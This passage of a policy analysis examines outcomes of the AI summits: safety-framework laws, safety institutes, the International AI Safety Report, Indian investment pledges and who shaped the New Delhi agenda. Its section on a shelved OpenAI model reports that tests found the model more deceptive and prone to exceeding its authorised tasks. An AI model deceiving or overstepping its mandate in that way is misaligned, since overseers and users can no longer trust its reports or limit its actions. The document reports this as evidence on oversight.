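Safety frameworks have since become a matter of law in the EU and some American states. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to write and publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute lists it and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect.

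The EU's AI Act creates duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks that could seriously affect society as a whole. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the EU's code of practice and supplying a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code has stricter rules on thresholds than the Seoul text. It requires them to be measurable and to include at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

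Mistral, one of the companies that never published the framework they promised at the Seoul summit, has signed the EU code. It will therefore have to give the AI Office a similar document if it offers a model that poses systemic risks. Meta published a framework but declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both remain subject to the Act itself.

These rules closely resemble the Seoul commitments, and Velasco and colleagues say the summits provided a base for the EU code, though they wrote before any of the rules were final. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento could also have borrowed the idea directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose policies were already public. Seoul probably made the borrowing easier, because it is simpler to require what twelve companies already do, at least on paper, than what only three do. This is a real contribution, though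 nobody has shown that the laws would have looked different without the Seoul commitments.

The laws also count against the strongest version of the AI Now Institute's argument, that voluntary promises replace enforceable rules, because California and the EU adopted such rules anyway. AI Now's underlying worry is still reasonable, because the 2026 index found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' positions on legislation would suggest.

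All of these laws come from rich places. A government in Nairobi or Dhaka may benefit if a developer makes a model safer for everyone, but it has no part in deciding which risks the framework covers or when a regulator should act.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model could do more complex work with less human help. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's own standards. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.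 OpenAI confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

A company tested a model before release, found a problem and held the model back, at some cost to itself. On the surface, this is what the Seoul signatories promised to do.

But OpenAI had a framework before Seoul, so it might well have done the same without the summit. The reason for the decision also doesn't fully fit the Seoul promise. METR lists three risk areas in OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Deception is not one of them, though Stelling and colleagues found that the framework also covers models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. By September 2026 OpenAI was also subject to California's law. It had a commercial reason too, because few customers want an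 agent that exceeds its instructions.

The shelving is good evidence that a company's internal standard can stop a release, but only weak evidence that a summit can. The case for crediting the Seoul summit would be stronger if OpenAI had named a published threshold that the model crossed, or if an outside body had confirmed the finding. OpenAI's leaders could also have chosen to release the model, because they had the power to overrule the company's internal safety advisory group. The Future of Life Institute had recommended removing that power two months earlier.

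### The two New Delhi promises

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine of the thirteen signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Companies from the Global South therefore played a larger part than at Seoul, although the four named are all from the host country.

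Under the first commitment, companies analyse how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). This is meant to help governments understand how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* explains. The data could be quite valuable because, although a labour ministry can survey employers, only the AI companies can see which tasks people are handing over to their models.

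The second commitment is to test models in more languages and cultural settings. A model that does well on English tests may do much worse in a language with little written material online, and a hospital or school buying it may have no way of knowing. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment clear but non-binding and the first of its kind, and give much of the credit to years of research and advocacy.

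Compliance will be harder to judge than it was after Seoul, when METR could count which companies had published a framework. The New Delhi signatories can choose their own tools and testing methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Two companies could therefore test their models in Swahili and produce results that can't be compared. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* calls for standardised monitoring that governments, researchers and communities could use to verify results, which would partly fix this.

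Some signatories were publishing usage data before the summit. Anthropic began its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, in February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Similar reports would fulfill the New Delhi promise without showing that it had changed anything. Better evidence of change would be a first report from a company that had never released such data, or figures detailed enough for a developing country's government to learn about its own workers.

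Fortune is generous in calling the two New Delhi promises "safety commitments". Better language testing can expose safety failures, but neither promise covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and neither gives a company any reason to hold back a model. The Seoul commitments still cover those risks for the companies that signed them, so the New Delhi promises add to the earlier ones without fixing their weaknesses. Russell's faint praise for the New Delhi results seems about right for these promises.

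### Safety institutes and their network

The governments' institutes have lasted longer than most summit announcements. The British one still operates, now as the AI Security Institute, and the American one has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that such institutes have spread to more countries. Each government funds and runs its own, which puts them on the third step of the yardstick. They come close to the fourth when they test a company's model and can publish the results, but that has depended largely on the company giving them access.

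Their international network began as a group of rich countries. According to the Australian Government, the leaders who agreed to it at Seoul represented Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya was the only member from the Global South.

Starting small was practical because a network of testing bodies needs members that can run tests. But it also meant that a group with almost no developing countries would work out how governments should test AI, including which dangers to test for first.

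### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Seoul resolved to support further editions of the scientific report that began at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It draws on more than 100 experts to assess what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it poses and how people might manage them, but makes no policy recommendations.

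The British state owns the copyright, and nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat work for the UK's AI Security Institute. The other five work for Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Bengio, who chairs the project, has final responsibility for the content, and the writers have full discretion over it. Governments therefore cannot remove passages they dislike, which is an advantage over a negotiated text.

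Global South countries contribute to the project mostly as advisers. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all nominated members of the expert panel, which gives technical feedback. The United States is not among the nominating countries. The Kenyan and British nominees have the same formal role. Of the authors' listed institutions, only Concordia AI, in Beijing, is in the Global South. The reviewers were a somewhat wider group that included the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company that works on language data.

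The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. It covers risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues explain that the narrower scope makes it a better complement to other work, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is sensible, but the summits' only regular scientific product no longer covers several concerns that matter to people who use AI without building it.

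Even so, the report is probably the series' most successful institution. It has continued through three changes of host, has a staff and is published regularly. Its effect on what governments do is harder to establish.

### Current AI and the two commons

The Paris summit produced Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest, such as open datasets and tools. It started with $400 million in commitments from the French government, foundations and companies, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. This gives it a better claim to the third step than most results of the series. India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were among the governments that supported it at the launch. That support does not give them a vote on how the partnership spends its money, and funders usually have the most influence over that.

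The New Delhi declaration gives its two platforms, the Global AI Impact Commons and the Trusted AI Commons, no budget, staff or governing body. Both could be especially useful to governments that cannot afford to develop everything themselves. Developing countries can use what others contribute, but they have no guaranteed say over what goes in or how its quality is checked.

A collection of examples can still be useful and costs little to run, but copying the examples is harder. A health ministry that wants to copy another country's screening tool needs the right to use it, data to test it on local patients, and money to adapt it. The governments that endorsed the declaration did not commit to providing any of these.

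## Investment announcements and what became of them

Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance Industries and the Adani Group, pledged a combined $210 billion at the New Delhi summit, mostly for data centres. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention a sum of money.

An investment pledge can pass through four stages. An announcement is a statement of intent, which a company can drop with little consequence beyond some embarrassment. A contract gives another party, such as a tenant or a builder, a claim against the company if it backs out. Financing means that owners or lenders have put up the money. A data centre counts as built once customers can run their work on it. The stages do not always come in this order, since a rich company can start building before it has a tenant. A company can also get government approval before it has signed a contract, taken out a loan or built anything, though newspapers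 report approvals as if they were progress on site.

### Who pledged what

Fortune reported most of the pledges below. The General Catalyst figure is from The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026).

| Company | Pledge | Period | Earlier announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion for data centres and other AI infrastructure | Seven years | Reliance launched its AI business in 2025 |
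| Adani Group | $100 billion for data centres running on renewable energy | By 2035 | Adani announced a $15 billion project with Google in 2025 |
| Microsoft | $50 billion across the Global South | By 2030 | Microsoft committed $17.5 billion to India in 2025 |
| General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm | $5 billion | Five years | None reported |
| Blackstone and other investors | $600 million for shares in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company | One investment | None reported |
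| Google | $60 million for AI in science and government | Not reported | Separate from the $15 billion project |

Some companies announced deals without stating their value. The engineering group Larsen & Toubro announced a venture with Nvidia, and the chipmaker AMD agreed to deploy up to 200 megawatts (MW) of capacity with the Indian IT company TCS. OpenAI became the first customer of TCS's data centre business, and having a paying customer put that project further along than most.

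A good part of the money was not new. Two weeks before the summit, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said nearly $70 billion was already flowing into AI infrastructure in India and that the figure could double by the end of the event, according to LexisNexis (2026). The summit can't have caused that earlier investment, though it may have brought some decisions forward. It also gave companies a reason to hold their announcements until a week when the prime minister and the world's press would be there.

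The sums are large for India but modest by the industry's standards. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) compared the $210 billion from Reliance and Adani with the more than $630 billion expected from American technology giants.

### Why the totals differ

Vaishnaw gave more than one total. On 17 February he spoke of up to $200 billion for infrastructure and about $17 billion in venture capital, according to Business Today (2026). On 20 February he put infrastructure at over $250 billion and venture capital and "deep tech" at about $20 billion, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026). On 2 March an official statement gave "over $200 billion", but for infrastructure, models, hardware and applications together. Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) gave $240 billion on the same day.

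The timing of the announcements does not fully explain this. Adani announced its $100 billion on 17 February and Reliance its $110 billion on 19 February. If the minister's earlier total had excluded Reliance, adding its pledge would have brought the total to more than $300 billion, so he had probably already heard about Reliance's plan.

The total depends more on which pledges are counted. Reliance and Adani together pledged $210 billion, which is enough for "over $200 billion". Adding General Catalyst's pledge and Microsoft's commitment to India gives about $233 billion, and a few smaller deals would bring that close to Rediff's figure. Counting Microsoft's whole $50 billion, most of which may go to other countries, would bring the total above $250 billion.

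Adani expects its own $100 billion to trigger another $150 billion of spending in related industries, such as server manufacturing, according to a list of summit deals from the broadcaster WDEZ. Adani has not promised that extra money, and the combined "$250 billion AI infrastructure ecosystem" is easy to confuse with the minister's total, which is also $250 billion.

### The two-year forecast

The totals above add up pledges that run for five, seven or almost ten years. Vaishnaw made a much more demanding forecast, that more than $200 billion would flow into India's AI sector within two years, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026), a government publication.

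If Reliance spends its $110 billion evenly over seven years, it will spend about $31 billion in the first two. Adani's $100 billion, spread evenly over the nine or ten years to 2035, would add about $21 billion in the same two years. Together they would spend about $52 billion, so other investors would have to provide roughly three quarters of the $200 billion.

It is hard to see who would supply the rest. In July 2026, IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) put global technology companies' commitments in India at nearly $80 billion "over the next few years". Even on the very generous assumption that all of it arrives within two years, along with the full $20 billion of venture capital and deep-tech money, the total is $152 billion, still about a quarter short. This total probably counts some buildings twice, because foreign companies rent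 space from Reliance and Adani or build with them.

Reliance and Adani could spend faster at the start, but even spreading Reliance's AI pledge equally would require $15.7 billion a year. Reliance's capital spending on all its businesses, from oil refining to supermarkets, was $15.2 billion in the year to March 2026, according to the chairman's address in Reliance Industries' *Growth is Life*. Meeting the pledge on schedule would therefore roughly double the group's spending unless it cut back elsewhere. Adani's pledge is smaller relative to its current spending. It averages a little over $10 billion a year, while the whole group's capital spending reached a record of about $16 billion in the same financial year, according to Kapoor (2026), *Adani Group Invests Record ₹1.5 Lakh Crore in Infrastructure in FY26*.

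Eight months into the two-year period, Reliance, the company with the largest pledge, showed no sign of the spending increase required for the minister's forecast to come true. On 30 October its finance chief, V Srikanth, told analysts that capital spending had been "almost flat" compared with recent quarters, according to Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026). The forecast could still prove correct, since the period does not end until February 2028.

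### What companies had contracted, financed and built

Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said at the summit that 120 MW of data centre capacity would come online later in 2026 (Kariappa 2026, *AI Impact Summit*). In June he repeated the promise to shareholders, for a site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. In October, Srikanth told analysts that 44 MW would be ready in "the next four to six months", and that "another 120-megawatt" was planned but would "take some time". He did not explain how the 44 MW related to Ambani's 120 MW. Either way, Reliance had promised 120 MW by December 2026 and now expected to have 44 MW running by about April 2027.

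A delay of some months is ordinary for a large building project and is little evidence of whether Reliance will spend the $110 billion. But it shows how much a plan can change between a summit announcement and a call with analysts, who have money at stake and ask follow-up questions.

| Project | Size | Position by early November 2026 | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance's own AI capacity | 120 MW promised for 2026 | 44 MW under way | Early 2027 for the 44 MW |
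| Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW | Agreement to build and lease | By mid-2028 |
| AdaniConneX for CoreWeave, Navi Mumbai | 240 MW | Tenant announced | First part in mid-2028 |
| AdaniConneX, Telangana | Five data centre projects | Short-term loan of $800 million | Not reported |
| Adani, Odisha | 1,000 MW | State approval, with land set aside | Not reported |

Reliance's agreement with Meta is the clearest example of a contract. Reliance will build a 168 MW data centre within two years and run it, and Meta will lease capacity there, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). The companies announced the agreement in June, four months after the summit.

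AdaniConneX, a joint venture between Adani and the data centre company EdgeConneX, has CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, as a tenant for its Navi Mumbai campus. The joint venture was also discussing a loan of about $1.5 billion with several foreign banks in November, though the terms were not final, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports AdaniConneX Seeks About $1.5 Billion for Data-Center Growth* (2026). If the loan goes ahead, it and the $800 million would together equal only about 2% of Adani's $100 billion pledge, though this is real progress at a normal pace for the industry.

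Investment totals based on headlines can easily count the same data centre twice or miss one, as announcements in Odisha show. In September, state officials cleared an Adani firm's ₹1.04 trillion (about $11 billion) data centre park and earmarked around 250 acres for it, according to Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026). Earlier that month, Adani and an Abu Dhabi company had signed an agreement with the state for a ₹500 billion data centre. One source told the newspaper that the larger project was separate, but nobody had officially said whether the Abu Dhabi company was involved.

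Company language can be just as confusing. Adani describes AdaniConneX's "existing platform" as 2 gigawatts (GW), yet the IT ministry put the capacity of all data centres in India at 1.57 GW in August. AdaniConneX was operating one centre, in Chennai, and building others in Mumbai, Pune and Hyderabad. The 2 GW must therefore include much capacity that does not exist yet.

In October, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) compared what Adani and Reliance had each invested in data centres with their targets. Adani had invested ₹84 billion (about $0.9 billion) in AdaniConneX since 2021, less than 1% of the ₹9.65 trillion it plans to spend on data centres, renewable energy and AI. The figure for Reliance is only ₹4.6 billion (about $50 million), but it seems to cover a single joint venture from 2023, so it probably leaves out Jamnagar and makes Reliance look further behind than it is.

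### Paris and Gujarat

Like the New Delhi summit, the earlier Paris AI summit came with a huge investment figure. On its eve, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France. The largest part came from the UAE, which offered between €30 billion and €50 billion. With a range that wide, the total was closer to an estimate than a budget. The €109 billion was more than 250 times the $400 million that Current AI, the summit's fund for public-interest AI, had at its launch.

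The French and Indian pledges are too recent to judge fairly. A much longer record exists for Vibrant Gujarat, a series of investment summits that the Indian state of Gujarat began in 2003, when Narendra Modi was its chief minister. Companies at these summits sign memorandums of understanding, non-binding statements of what they intend to build.

The results look good by number of projects. Companies proposed 104,872 projects at the Vibrant Gujarat summits between 2003 and 2019 and had commissioned more than 71,000 of them, or about 68%, according to Gujarat's Socio Economic Review for 2022–23, as reported in Outlook Business' *More Than 71,000 Vibrant Gujarat Projects Implemented*.

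The summits' record looks very poor when measured by money invested. Three summits between 2011 and 2016 drew investment intentions of ₹57.83 trillion, but Business Standard found that companies carried out industrial projects worth only ₹1.16 trillion in the same period, about 2% of the intended investment. Neighbouring Maharashtra, which held no investment summit, had such projects worth ₹1.01 trillion.

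The two percentages cover different years, and the 2% is probably too low because it allows almost no time for the later pledges and relies on one kind of official filing. Figures for renewable energy alone are easier to compare because they come from one state department and cover the same set of agreements. Madhyamam reported that, of 559 agreements up to 2017, companies had completed 105 (19%) and dropped 307. They had invested ₹403 billion, or 7.35%, of the ₹5.48 trillion they proposed. The projects were supposed to create over 192,000 jobs but created 12,343.

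Small projects seem to have survived better than big ones. The average renewable energy proposal was worth about ₹9.8 billion, but the 105 completed projects would have averaged only ₹3.8 billion even if they had received all the actual investment. The total number of agreements across all sectors also includes many that never involved money. Gujarat Samachar's *What picture do the investment figures paint for the Vibrant Gujarat Summit?* reports at least 20,000 of these in education alone, and says that the state keeps no official record comparing agreements with actual investment. The newspaper's own figures for the share of agreements abandoned are inconsistent, ranging from about 26% to 35%.

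When a review found that just over 1% of the money promised in 2011 had arrived about a year later, state officials told Business Today that any large project takes five to seven years. That timescale is a good reason not to write off the New Delhi pledges in 2026, but also to doubt that $200 billion will arrive in two years.

If Reliance and Adani delivered at the same rate as Gujarat's renewable energy projects, their $210 billion would come to about $15 billion. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the two groups have far more cash than many of the companies that signed in Gujarat, and demand for AI computing is strong. But their two pledges make up most of the New Delhi total, and in Gujarat large projects were more likely to disappear.

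### The case for counting investment as a result

Investment announced at summits can matter more than critics acknowledge. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune. A government whose researchers can't get compute must rely on a foreign company's claims about how a model performs in local languages, and can't train its own if the foreign one is unsuitable or becomes unavailable. On this view, a country needs compute to influence how AI develops, and a data centre may strengthen its position more than another paragraph in a declaration would.

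Under the IndiaAI Mission, India's government offers start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies time on more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, for ₹65 (about 70 US cents) an hour each. A university team could run eight of them day and night for a month for about $4,000. During India's AI summit, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more GPUs within weeks.

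But the scheme existed before the summit. The IndiaAI Mission's total budget, which covers more than compute, is a little over ₹103 billion, or about $1.1 billion. That is about 0.5% of what Reliance and Adani pledged. The private pledges would support the same argument if ordinary Indian users could use the capacity on similar terms.

Ambani called the scarcity and cost of compute the biggest hurdle for AI in India, and promised affordable services in 22 Indian languages. He expects the first 120 MW at Jamnagar to provide the equivalent of more than 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is over three times the number of GPUs in the enlarged public scheme, though the two counts use different units. The added capacity could help Indian start-ups considerably, depending on what Reliance charges and whom it serves first.

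### Who owns the capacity

A data centre in India does not necessarily give Indians more compute. According to the companies' joint statement, Meta's capacity at Jamnagar will serve "Meta's global infrastructure", including its core business. Srikanth described a similar arrangement at a site that Reliance is building for a large cloud company, which he did not name. Reliance owns the building and provides electricity and telecoms, while the foreign customer pays for the GPUs and decides how they are used.

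Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in his New Delhi speech that every government and hospital that depends on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", Fortune reported. Mensch has an interest in making this argument because Mistral sells an alternative to the American companies, but access to the button is a useful test of control. Under a lease like Meta's, the tenant has most of the control. The Indian state keeps some because it can regulate or tax a building on its territory and, in an extreme case, cut off the building's electricity.

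Patrika's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, argues that India is becoming a computing and server hub for foreign companies instead of building its own models, and raises the possibility that it will end up as merely a "digital back office". Two projects planned in Odisha are exceptions. The Indian company HCLTech plans a ₹143 billion data centre with Sarvam, one of the Indian developers that signed the New Delhi company commitments, and another Indian venture plans a 120 MW "sovereign AI campus". Both are much smaller than Adani's project in the state.

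### Who bears the costs

Adani's Odisha park would create about 1,000 jobs, or roughly one per $11 million of investment and four per acre. A data centre may also help create jobs in companies that use it, but those jobs could be anywhere with a good connection, while people near the site live with the building and its demand for power.

At 1 GW, the park alone would equal almost two thirds of India's data centre capacity in August 2026, and the IT ministry projects that national capacity will reach nearly 8 GW by 2030. If electricity supply does not keep up, households and other businesses will compete with data centres for power.

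Reliance and Meta have partly addressed this concern at Jamnagar. They plan to run the site on renewable energy and cool it with desalinated seawater, which spares local rivers and groundwater but takes extra electricity. Meta is separately backing nearly 1 GW of renewable energy in India. That capacity is far above the data centre's 168 MW, but solar and wind farms produce well below their maximum for most of the year. Seawater cooling is only practical near a coast, so the inland Odisha site, at Naraj, will need another cooling method.

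These are the companies' choices, and another developer could choose differently. One of the Carnegie India essays criticised the lack of environmental rules for the new data centres, which leaves nearby residents relying on each developer's goodwill.

The public also helps to pay for these investments. India has classed data centres as infrastructure since its 2022–23 budget, which makes it easier for them to borrow, and has added a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve cloud customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Indian operators such as Reliance and Adani still pay tax. Because India gives up tax on those foreign companies' worldwide cloud sales for two decades, its return depends more on tax from the Indian companies that build and run the data centres, some jobs, and whatever access its citizens can buy. Governments usually defend such relief by arguing that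 the investment would otherwise go elsewhere, and companies do compare countries before they build.

### How little reaches smaller countries

India is the summit's most favourable example of investment in the Global South, because it has over a billion potential customers, its own conglomerates and a government with a $1.1 billion AI programme. Reliance's and Adani's pledges are for India alone. Among the largest pledges, only Microsoft's covers the rest of the Global South. If its $50 billion includes the $17.5 billion for India, that leaves $32.5 billion by 2030 for well over a hundred other countries. Google and Adani plan to spend almost half that amount in one Indian city, Visakhapatnam.

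African governments have tried to raise money on a similar scale. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawing on public, private and philanthropic money. The sum was a target for what others might contribute, so it was less firm than even the New Delhi pledges, where a named company said it would spend its own money. But a fund that African governments help to run could put compute where users need it, while a company will usually build where it expects the best return.

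### India joins Pax Silica

On the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure semiconductor supplies and build up advanced manufacturing among its members, partly to counter China. Fortune reported that Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel were already members, and described India's entry as a sign of warmer relations with Washington after a dispute over Indian purchases of Russian oil.

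The alliance makes the investment pledges more likely to succeed because it brings a closer relationship with the US government, which controls the export of American chips. The planned data centres depend on these chips. Reliance, for example, is installing Nvidia's GB300 processors at Jamnagar.

It also fits the bargain Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, offered at the summit. He urged countries to build their own AI capabilities on top of American technology, and said that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for anyone. He is probably right about self-sufficiency, but a country that builds on American chips, in data centres with American tenants, has less freedom to disagree with the US government about how to govern AI.

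This makes India's "third way" between the major AI powers less credible. India could argue that its seat in an alliance that shapes the supply of chips is worth more than neutrality without chips. Most of the countries it hoped to speak for lack that option because they cannot offer a market or engineers like India's.

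## Who attended and who ran the programme: the counts

People and countries can take part in a summit at four levels. They can attend, speak, help set the agenda, or help decide what the summit produces. Most published figures for New Delhi measure attendance, the level with the least influence.

| Level | What it involves | Figures for New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | Entering the venue or sending a delegation | About 600,000 visitors; about 118 countries |
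| Speaking | Addressing a session or joining a panel | More than 3,250 speakers |
| Setting the agenda | Choosing the themes, the sessions and who gets the main stage | Government bodies helped organise about 40% of events; companies and trade bodies organised about 35% |
| Deciding | Settling what a declaration or commitment contains | No direct count; 90 countries endorsed the declaration |

Some countries took part at one level but not another. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) lists Uganda and Zimbabwe as speakers in the plenary session, but neither endorsed the declaration. China endorsed the declaration but did not speak in the plenary.

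### What the attendance figures count

India's IT ministry put in-person attendance at about 600,000 and live-stream views at 900,000. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares the attendance total with the far smaller ones for Paris and Bletchley.

IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said at the closing press conference that more than 500,000 visitors had enjoyed the exhibition, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). The ministry did not explain how it counted them. *Scaling the summit* (2026), an article in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, gives the same number but calls it "footfalls", which normally means entries, so a student who came on three days would count three times.

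*India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, a newsletter from the Indian news site BOOM, gives a much lower figure of 250,000 registered visitors. This might be the forecast, because DW (2026) reported that organisers expected about 250,000 people. But both totals could be right if 250,000 people registered and came an average of 2.4 times each over the six days, which would make 600,000 visits. At some point before the summit the ministry had only about 35,000 registrations, so most visitors probably signed up late. That would fit a mostly local crowd, since people coming from abroad usually have to plan earlier.

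Shaastra describes the exhibits that many of them came for. Google had a simulated cricket pitch where visitors could bat and get feedback from an AI coach, and other stands had robots and holograms. A grandfather with a small boy went around asking where the robots were. Families may well have learned something from the visit. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official whom Alanoca and Okolo cite, also welcomed the fact that this was the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only. But Bletchley had no public exhibition, so comparing the two totals mostly means comparing a trade fair with an invitation-only meeting.

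Government delegations are easier to compare. More than 20 heads of state or government and about 60 ministers were due in New Delhi. Velasco and colleagues note that only some of the countries that signed the Bletchley declaration joined the leaders' session on the summit's second day. New Delhi was the broader meeting of governments, even without counting the exhibition.

The timing kept some people away. Nelson pointed out that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Shaastra reports that China sent no delegation because of the holiday, although Digital Watch lists a Chinese vice minister who did not speak.

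The exhibition was less international than the number of delegations suggests. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, lists pavilions from "13 countries", counting Africa as one. Of the other twelve, only Tajikistan is in the Global South. A pavilion costs money and mainly suits countries with products to sell, so the list shows who could afford to promote their industry at the exhibition, but it is weak evidence about who was welcome.

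### A quarter of a million pledges

The summit also set a world record when the government's IndiaAI programme and the chipmaker Intel's Indian arm collected 250,946 pledges for an AI responsibility campaign in 24 hours on 16 and 17 February, according to Guinness World Records' *Most pledges received for an AI responsibility campaign in 24 hours* (2026). The organisers had initially aimed for 5,000, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Guinness Record Marks India’s AI Resolve* (2026).

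People who took the pledge promised to use AI safely, avoid spreading false information, respect privacy and "mitigate bias", among other things. They received a digital badge and access to online courses. The pledge was only in English, and most of those who took it were from India, where the government was mobilising colleges across the country.

The record is a fair measure of how many people the Indian government can reach in a day. It has no bearing on rules for AI, because the pledge covers only how individuals use the technology. Ordinary users can do very little about bias in a company's model, and the campaign did not ask any company to address it. The campaign therefore does not meet even the first step of the yardstick, a shared statement by governments or companies.

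### Who spoke

New India Samachar counted more than 500 sessions and 3,250 speakers and panellists. It did not break down the speakers and panellists by sector, country or gender, so the total does not show whether they included hundreds of farmers' representatives and union organisers or almost none.

A count of speakers would also treat all slots as equal, although a place beside the prime minister is worth far more than a place on some panels. Alanoca and Okolo report that the summit's only all-women panel, with Nelson and the journalist Karen Hao, got the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

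### Who set the agenda

The Global South's largest gain at this level was that one of its governments ran the summit. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), which predates the New Delhi meeting, found a "glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in the field; the UK, South Korea and France had led the recent high-level meetings. Hosting gave India control over the themes, the guest list and the main stage, while other developing countries had to rely on India to raise their concerns.

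India held five online consultations in June 2025, where more than 300 participants commented on the summit's themes, agenda and format, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance*. The chairs of the summit's seven working groups later held their own consultations, and IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, took part in three of them (IT for Change, 2026).

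Some of this advice seems to have had an effect. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, contributed to two of the summit's expert groups and says this helped shape the companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. This is the coalition's own account, and it cannot speak for civil society alone because its members include companies. Still, it is a plausible example of outsiders influencing a result without a place on the main stage.

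Apar Gupta's analysis from just before the summit is the most detailed look at the programme. Gupta examined 793 public events and found that Indian government bodies helped organise about 40% of them (roughly 320). These bodies included the national IT ministry and the IT departments of states such as Goa, Odisha and Telangana. Multinational companies and industry associations, from the largest technology firms to start-ups and chambers of commerce, accounted for another 35% (roughly 280). That left around 200 for everybody else, including universities, international organisations and civil society.

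Gupta also did what he calls a "rough keyword analysis". Words such as "innovation", "growth", "efficiency", "productivity", "scale" and "infrastructure" appeared throughout the agenda. "Human rights", "accountability", "exclusion", "surveillance", "bias", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. He concluded that the government and large technology companies held the power to set the agenda.

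The organiser shares are the stronger half of this analysis, but they have limits. Gupta worked from the planned programme, and organisers may have added, dropped or moved events afterwards. His total of 793 is well above the official figure of just over 500 sessions, perhaps because he counted events that the government did not. He does not explain how he treated joint events, such as a session that a ministry ran with a charity. A host government can also be expected to organise much of its own summit, and nobody has published the same figures for Paris, the obvious comparison.

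The keyword count is weaker. Gupta gives no numbers for any word, so others cannot easily check the count. He looked for growth terms across the whole agenda but reports the absence of rights terms only for high-level plenaries, which are a small part of it. Rights terms may have been more common in the titles of smaller sessions.

Session titles are also a poor guide to what people discuss. The title of the Leaders' Plenary, "Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance", contains none of Gupta's rights terms, but Brazil's President Lula used his speech there to link the regulation of large technology companies to human rights, and Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office called for developers to build human rights into AI products from the start. A keyword count of titles would miss both speeches, and it would include a session with "accountability" in its title even if nobody there asked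 a company a hard question.

Alanoca and Okolo cite a mapping of the agenda by Gupta's organisation, the Internet Freedom Foundation, as confirmation that the programme left little room for accountability. The mapping is probably the same analysis as Gupta's, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### The plenary and the roundtable

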